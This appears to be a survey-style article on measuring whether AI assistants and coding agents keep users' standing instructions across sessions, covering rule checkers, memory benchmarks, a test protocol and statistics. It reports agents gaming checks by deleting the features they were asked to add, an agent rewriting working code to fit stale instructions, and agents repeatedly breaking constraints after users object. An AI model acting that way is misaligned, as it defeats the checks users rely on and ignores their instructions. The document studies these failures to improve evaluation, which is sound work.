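Voria and colleagues' results give a rough estimate of how many instructions to programming agents can be checked automatically. They found 8,726 explicit instructions in developers' files that an agent could act on. A language model judged that the finished work would show whether the agent had followed 6,552 of them. It may not show whether the agent ran a particular tool, for instance, because doing so may leave no trace in the files. The researchers obtained checking programs for 4,123 instructions, and 71.3% of the programs in a sample they inspected were correct. If that rate holds for all the programs, about a third of the 8,726 instructions had a correct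 check. A small model wrote the programs, so a stronger one could probably do better.

In one TellOnce test, 19 of 31 rules similarly concerned things that its software could not reliably judge from the events it observed. The software correctly declined to write checks for these. For the other 12, it produced 8 checks that passed every validation case.

Ready-made controls cover even fewer instructions. *When "Do Not" Is Not deny* (Yan, 2026) compared the security rules in 481 public instruction files for Claude Code with the controls built into the program. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how strictly Yan defined a match. For example, a built-in setting can block the command that publishes a software package, but none can recognise a customer's secret in a log. Rules about the two look alike in the file, so a developer can't tell from it which one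 the program can enforce. An assistant that enforces only some of its user's instructions should tell the user which ones.

A second language model can judge rules that ordinary code cannot. *ContextCov* (2026) turns instruction files into checks. It uses code to inspect commands, source files and project structure, and a language model to check architectural rules that depend on meaning. The second model can also misread a rule, so some of the original problem remains. Its advantage is that it only looks for violations and doesn't also have to complete a task, such as finding a cheap fare.

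The model itself will mostly have to apply instructions about tone and style, and it should sometimes set them aside. Bans on particular actions, such as booking, paying or deleting, are better suited to a separate check. The agent needs a tool to carry out these actions, so software can inspect each one first, and a mistake may be expensive or impossible to undo.

### Errors, costs and wrong rules

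Even an accurate checker can raise many false alarms if violations are rare. TellOnce's model-based checker correctly flagged 23 of 24 violations and wrongly flagged 2 of 24 acceptable results. If an agent broke a rule in 10 of 100 cases, a checker with those rates would flag about 17 cases, and 7 or 8 of them would be false alarms. The estimate is rough because the rates come from 48 cases, but it shows why the October version lets an agent appeal against a check.

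Agents can also satisfy a check in a way the user doesn't want. In *Fixed or Deleted?*, Wynter (2026) planted 31 violations of project rules in 25 proposed software changes. Three models tried to repair each change five times without help and five times with findings from CodeAssure, a checker that Wynter's company sells. A repair counted only if the program still compiled and kept the new feature.

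| Model | Repaired alone | Repaired with the checker | Cost per change alone | Cost with the checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 69% | $0.18 | $0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 46% | 90% | $0.06 | $0.17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 45% | 93% | $0.91 | $1.73 |

These figures show that recent models can use specific feedback well, but not how often they ignore rules they know. Without the checker, the models often had to infer the rules from the code, whereas the checker reported which rule they had broken and where.

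Without the checker, Fable 5.1 eliminated the violation in 44 of 125 runs by deleting a feature that the change was meant to add. CodeAssure also warns agents about such deletions. When Wynter turned this warning off, the number of runs with deleted features rose from 0 to 17 for Fable and from 2 to 29 for Sonnet. A travel assistant could satisfy the 9 a.m. check by booking nothing, or by choosing a 9:40 flight that arrives after the meeting. The software therefore has to check that the booking meets both the request and the rule.

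Checking roughly doubled or tripled the cost of each change in Wynter's test. Even so, Sonnet with the checker repaired twice as many changes as Fable alone, at about a fifth of the cost. The time that other designs add varies widely. TellOnce took about 42 seconds per round in its June test, within a few seconds of an agent without memory. Zhao and Wu's method increased the time DeepSeek-Chat needed for the simulated week from 1.3 to 16.4 minutes. Comparing a departure time with 9:00 adds almost no time or expense, so these matter mainly for rules that need another model's judgement.

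A wrong rule is harder to get around once software enforces it. If the system records 9 p.m. instead of 9 a.m., or applies the rule to everyone the user books for, the check will block good flights every time. A model that reads the same faulty note might detect the error. TellOnce can also replace a valid rule by mistake when it misreads a later correction, and someone then has to restore the old rule by hand.

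Large collections of rules make such mistakes more likely. As the number of stored rules in TellOnce grew from 47 to 497, it went from selecting 93% of the rules relevant to a task to selecting 80%, and the share of its selections that were relevant fell from 85% to 70%. A user can catch a faulty rule early if the assistant shows the rule's full record when creating it and names the rule whenever a check changes a booking.

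## How to test whether a standing instruction holds across sessions

A check on departure times can stop a forbidden booking, but it doesn't show how often the assistant would attempt one. To find out, a tester has to state the rule in one session, let weeks of other conversations pass, and then ask for a flight in a new session. Existing benchmarks test parts of this, but mostly with facts and tastes rather than instructions.

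### From recalling facts to acting on preferences

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 500 questions about long chat histories. Most test recall, such as one in which a user mentions a commute of 45 minutes each way and later asks, "How long is my commute to work?" A few come closer to testing whether the assistant acts on what it remembers. In one, a user who owns a Sony camera asks for accessories, and the assistant should suggest compatible ones.

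A small part of the study used real, separate sessions. In August 2024, people typed three to six short sessions into ChatGPT and then asked a question in a new one. ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, answered 58% of 97 questions correctly, compared with 92% for GPT-4o with the whole history in its prompt. The researchers found that ChatGPT tended to overwrite important details as the chat continued. This supports the first view, at least for facts. OpenAI has since rebuilt ChatGPT's memory.

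*Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) introduced PrefEval, which tests whether a model acts on a user's preferences. It pairs each of 1,000 preferences with a request for which an ordinary answer would probably go against the preference. For example, a user who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans. Unrelated chats separate the preference from the request, but everything is in one prompt, so the model does not have to remember the preference from one session to the next.

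The paper is best known for reporting that most models followed fewer than 10% of preferences after ten turns without special prompting. In its detailed results, the six main models, from the Claude 3, Llama 3 and Mistral families, followed 10% to 17% of preferences the user had stated outright and 6% to 11% of those the user had only implied.

Zhao and colleagues also tested newer models, but only on requests for restaurants while travelling. They used about 56 requests, so each figure could be off by as much as 13 percentage points.

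| Model | 10 turns | 10 turns, with reminder | 300 turns | 300 turns, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7% | 45% | 2% | 2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7% | 91% | 9% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 7% | 98% | 5% | 23% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50% | 98% | 11% | 70% |
| o1-preview | 50% | 98% | 14% | 98% |
| o4-mini | 23% | 98% | 2% | 54% |
| o3 | 71% | 100% | 5% | 43% |

The reminder was an instruction to consider the user's earlier preferences, but it did not repeat them. After ten turns, it raised GPT-4o from 7% to 98%, so the model could find and follow the preference but did not do so unprompted, as the second view predicts. After 300 turns, the reminder helped most models much less, so they probably also had trouble finding or using the preference. Newer models have since replaced all seven.

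Neither benchmark says much about preferences that keep changing. Uddin, Shubham and colleagues (2026), in *From Recall to Forgetting*, built Memora for this purpose, with simulated conversations that cover a week, a month or three months. The three-month version has almost 2,000 sessions per user. Its score rewards current information and penalises outdated information:

score = max(0, *P* − *λ*(1 − *A*))

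Here *P* is the share of the required current items that the answer includes, *A* is the share of outdated items that it avoids, and *λ* is the number of outdated items divided by the number of all items. Suppose an answer should include three current items and avoid one outdated item. If it includes all four, it scores 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. That score is reasonable for a list of film recommendations but too high for a booking, where an assistant that applies a single withdrawn rule can reject the right flight.

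GPT-5.2 scored 53 out of 100 on recommendations in the three-month version, with as much of the history as would fit in its prompt. Six memory systems that used GPT-4o-mini scored between 34 and 46. Uddin and colleagues read 25 bad recommendations from the best memory system and attributed 16 to outdated preferences that the system had not dropped.

*PERMA* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested systems with requests for help at three points: before the user had revealed a relevant preference, soon afterwards, and after many unrelated sessions. The first point shows how well a system does by guessing. All the memory systems, again using GPT-4o-mini, did worse at the third point than at the second.

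*PERMA* also shows how much the form of a test matters. The memory system MemOS picked the right answer from a list 81% of the time, but its first free reply satisfied a simulated user only 55% of the time. For requests that drew on several areas of the user's life, the figures were 73% and 31%. A travel assistant has to write its own answer, so the lower figures are more relevant. Some of the difference may not come from memory, because the simulated user also rejected replies that left the task unfinished.

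Among recent benchmarks, PraxisMemBench, from *Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (2026), comes closest to a full test. Agents work with applications for travel, shopping and other tasks over 500 sessions, and the benchmark scores their actions separately from their answers to questions about memory. But the memory questions have their own sessions, so the scores alone do not show whether an agent could recall the particular thing it failed to act on.

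### A full protocol

A full test would use a few hundred instructions, chosen so that it is clear whether an answer follows them. The tester states each instruction in an ordinary session, closes the session, and runs weeks of unrelated sessions using the product's real memory, including any background process that rewrites notes. Each run below starts from an identical copy of that memory. If the product does not allow copying, the tester can give several accounts the same history.

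| Run | What happens | Which view it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The user asks, "Have I told you anything about early flights?" | First: the assistant can't answer if the rule is lost |
| Action | The user asks for the cheapest way to reach Denver | All five: the other runs help to explain a failure |
| No memory | The same request, with memory turned off | None: it measures compliance by luck |
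| General reminder | The same request, plus "keep my standing instructions in mind" | Second: compliance should rise if the note is in the prompt |
| Rule beside the request | The user repeats the rule and then makes the request | Third and fourth: failures should continue |
| Outside the scope | The user asks for the cheapest flight for a colleague | Fifth: the assistant may wrongly apply the rule |
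| Change | In May the user moves the limit to 8 a.m., and the cheapest flight leaves at 8:20 | First: the system may have lost the update |
| Withdrawal | In May the user drops the rule | Fifth: the assistant may still apply it |
| Competing request | A later flight costs $10 more in one version and $300 more in another | Third and fourth: breaches should rise with the saving |

The tester needs a log of each prompt to tell whether the assistant failed to retrieve a note or retrieved it but did not follow it. The log should include the stored notes, because *MemAudit* (2026) found that agents could complete a task and satisfy a simulated user without leaving a usable record for later sessions.

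Users withdraw rules in different ways, and the test should cover more than one. *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) studied agents that had saved a user's doubtful claim and relied on it in a later chat. With the model MiniMax-M3, taking the claim back in conversation lowered later failures only from 36.3% to 33.6% for one agent. Explicitly editing the stored notes over two turns lowered them from 35.3% to 29.9%. The study tested claims, not instructions, but a spoken "forget that rule" could similarly leave the old note in place. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), *TriggerBench* measures whether an agent recalls a constraint in time, but not whether the constraint still has any authority.

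Circumstances can also change without the user saying so. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex CLI on projects whose instruction files no longer matched the code. The agents' choices matched the existing code only about 4% of the time, and Codex CLI rewrote working code to fit the old file in 20 of 80 runs. Adding one sentence raised the share to 91%. A test that only rewarded obedience would have missed that these agents followed old instructions too readily.

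The way the tester states the rule can make the test too easy. *Repair as Representational Work* (2026) used short chats to try to reproduce a problem the researcher had seen in real projects, where coding assistants lost constraints. The constraint survived in all 15 trials that could be judged. But the user had given it in its own message, and the work never became a long project with many files. A fair test should also include rules that users mention in passing.

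### What 200 instructions can show

Suppose the assistant recalls 180 of 200 instructions and acts on 117 of those. The utilisation rate is 117 / 180 = 65%, and its 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.65 × 0.35 / 180) = 0.07

so the true rate is probably between 58% and 72%. The recall-compliance gap is 63 / 200 = 31.5%.

This margin assumes that the 180 results are independent. If they come from 20 simulated users with nine recalled instructions each, one badly written user can affect nine results. With a correlation of 0.1 between results for the same user, the margin grows by a factor of √(1 + 8 × 0.1) = 1.34, to about 9 points. Adding users therefore narrows the margin more than giving the same users more instructions.

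The no-memory run and the run with the rule beside the request serve as low and high reference points for the result. Suppose the assistant also follows 4 of the 20 instructions it can't recall, for a total of 121, or 60.5%. If it follows 20% with no memory and 95% with the rule beside the request, its effective retention is (60.5 − 20) / (95 − 20) = 0.54, or a little over half of the effect that the instructions could have had.

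The other runs help to explain the 63 failures. Suppose the logs show that the note was missing from the prompt in 28 of them. Those 28 fit the first view, even though the assistant passed the recall test. If a general reminder fixes 20 of the other 35, those 20 fit the second view. The last 15 may fit the third or fourth view, and comparing results at the two price differences shows whether a larger saving leads to more breaches.

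An assistant may answer the same request differently each time, so some of the 35 failed requests would succeed if the tester repeated them without a reminder. The tester therefore has to repeat each request equally often with and without the reminder and compare the results. Without this comparison, an experiment that adds a reminder only after failures exaggerates how much the reminder helps.

### Rules that should hold every time

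A user who says "never" does not want a good average. If an assistant follows a rule on 95% of occasions, and the occasions are independent, the chance that it gets through 20 of them without a breach is

0.95<sup>20</sup> = 0.36

It would need to follow the rule 99.5% of the time to have a 90% chance of 20 clean bookings.

Assistants with the same average can also behave very differently. One might follow every rule 95% of the time, so that only 36% of its rules would be followed on all of 20 occasions. Another might always follow 95% of its rules and never follow the rest, perhaps because it never stored them. Users of the second assistant would soon discover which rules don't work and could correct them or book those flights themselves, while users of the first would never know which booking to check.

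Real coding agents look more like the second. Voria and colleagues studied instruction files for GitHub Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex across many sessions. Compliance averaged 59.8% per instruction, but the median was 100%. Most instructions had few chances to fail, though. The median instruction applied to only three code changes, and about a quarter to just one.

If an assistant follows a rule on three occasions, that is weak evidence that it follows the rule reliably. An assistant that broke the rule 63% of the time would still have a 5% chance of getting through three occasions without a breach. To show with 95% confidence that an assistant follows a rule at least 99% of the time, a tester needs 299 independent occasions without a breach.

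Occasions in the same session are not independent either. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) found that compliance with a rules file tended to fall as the agent wrote more code, so 20 bookings in one long session are a poor substitute for 20 bookings in separate sessions. As well as the average, a useful report would give the share of instructions that were never breached and the number of occasions on which each one applied.

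### Wrong answers, lenient judges and unreliable users

A benchmark's answer key can be wrong. *We audited LoCoMo* (Penfield Labs, 2026) reports 99 errors in the benchmark's 1,540 answers, or 6.4%, so a perfect system would score about 93.6%. One answer names a Ferrari 488 GTB, although the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the picture's caption describes a red sports car. By the audit's count, 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. One of the auditors works on a memory system and so has a stake in the findings, but the audit lists every error and includes its scripts, so others can check it against the dataset.

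Penfield Labs also wrote a deliberately wrong answer to every LoCoMo question, keeping to the right topic but leaving out the right details. GPT-4o-mini, the usual judge for LoCoMo, accepted 63% of these vague answers, though it rejected about 89% of answers with specific errors such as a wrong name or date. A system can therefore score well by finding roughly the right conversation without extracting the answer from it.

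Yuan and colleagues used these questions to compare search and storage methods. Errors in the answer key would lower every method's score by a similar amount, so the 20-point difference between search methods is probably real despite them. Differences of a few points are less certain. Penfield calculates in *Proposal* that 56% of comparisons between systems on a single category of LoCoMo questions are indistinguishable from noise.

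The scoring software can also have bugs. Developers of the open-source memory system AutoMem found that their scoring program had been looking for dates in the wrong place. Fixing this raised the system's score on questions about time from 22% to 92%. The program had also been giving the system full marks in a category that had no answer key.

A judge's errors also make assistants look more alike than they are. Suppose a judge passes 95% of the answers that follow a rule and 20% of those that break it. An assistant that follows 65% of its rules would score 0.65 × 95% + 0.35 × 20% = 69%, and one that follows 95% would score 91%. The measured difference would be about 22.5 points instead of the real 30.

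For the flight rule, software can compare the departure time with 9:00, so the tester doesn't need a judge model. For other instructions, the tester can check the judge by mixing in answers known to be wrong and counting how many it accepts. *MemAudit* repeated its scoring with different judges, and only systems that had been almost tied changed order. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* describes how to find faulty questions by looking for unusual patterns in how models answer them, so that experts can review those questions first.

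*PersonaForge* (2026) warns that a simulated user with an inconsistent personality can contradict itself within a session. If such a user bans early flights and later praises a 6 a.m. departure, the tester can't tell whether the assistant should still apply the rule. People should therefore read a sample of the conversations and confirm that each instruction is still in force when the test begins.

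People should also confirm that the statement being tested is an instruction. *DyadMem* (2026) does not accept the word "like", a single purchase or a single complaint as proof of a lasting fact about a user. That rule excludes many passing remarks, but it can still admit a lasting taste such as "I'm not a morning person". For this test, a statement should count as an instruction only if people agree that breaching it would be a mistake even if the forbidden option were cheaper.

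An assistant that mentions every stored rule in every answer would score very well on recall and might score well on action. Cases where the rule should not apply, such as the colleague's flight and the withdrawn rule, reveal this habit. Suppose one assistant applies the rule in 95% of the cases where it should and 60% of the cases where it should not, while for another the figures are 80% and 5%. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives 35 points for the first assistant and 75 for the other. The tester should still publish both figures for each assistant, because a user with a severe allergy may prefer the one that gives too many warnings.

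### Do users have to repeat themselves?

The best test of an assistant's memory might be to count how often people have to repeat a correction. The main studies of real use don't report this count, but some report something close to it.

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 sessions between developers and coding agents, including Cursor, Claude Code and Codex. GPT-5.4 searched the sessions for episodes in which the developer objected to something the agent had done, and found 16,118. In 38% of them, the agent had broken an explicit constraint. Some agents kept breaking constraints after repeated objections, for instance by asking for confirmation when the developer had told them not to.

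GPT-5.4 attributed only 4% of the episodes to lost context and 36% to a failure to follow a clearly received instruction. This seems to count against the first view, but only weakly. The logs do not include the model's prompt, so an instruction that a summary had dropped could look like one the agent ignored. The labels for causes also matched those of human experts only 72% of the time.

When a session had a problem, the next session on the same project also had one 52% of the time, compared with 34% after a session without any. Agents forgetting corrections could explain this, but so could a difficult project or a developer who complains more readily. Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less and less often, but a growing share of their objections were about broken constraints.

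*SWE-chat* (2026), whose earlier release supplied some of these sessions, had grown to 707 projects by September 2026. It divides objections into corrections, rejections and reports that something does not work, but has no separate category for repeated corrections. In one of its examples, an agent kept changing the wrong animation setting despite being corrected.

Outside programming, the evidence is thinner. *RecalibrateGPT* (2026) collected 96 examples of corrections that 12 daily chatbot users often retyped. One wrote, "I kept retyping the same constraints because the answer drifted". The researchers had asked for such examples, so the number does not show how common such corrections are. *UXBench Pro* (2026) had assistants redo replies that had failed in real use. A judge model accepted 55% of the new replies where the original problem was a factual error, but only about a third where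 it was length or formatting, which are common subjects of standing instructions.

The companies that run assistants could directly measure how often users repeat corrections. Out of every 100 corrections that users clearly meant to last, they could count how many the same user had to make again within 90 days, in a situation where the first one still applied. The count would have to include only people who kept using the assistant for that kind of task, because someone who gives up and books their own flights, for example, won't repeat a correction about booking flights.
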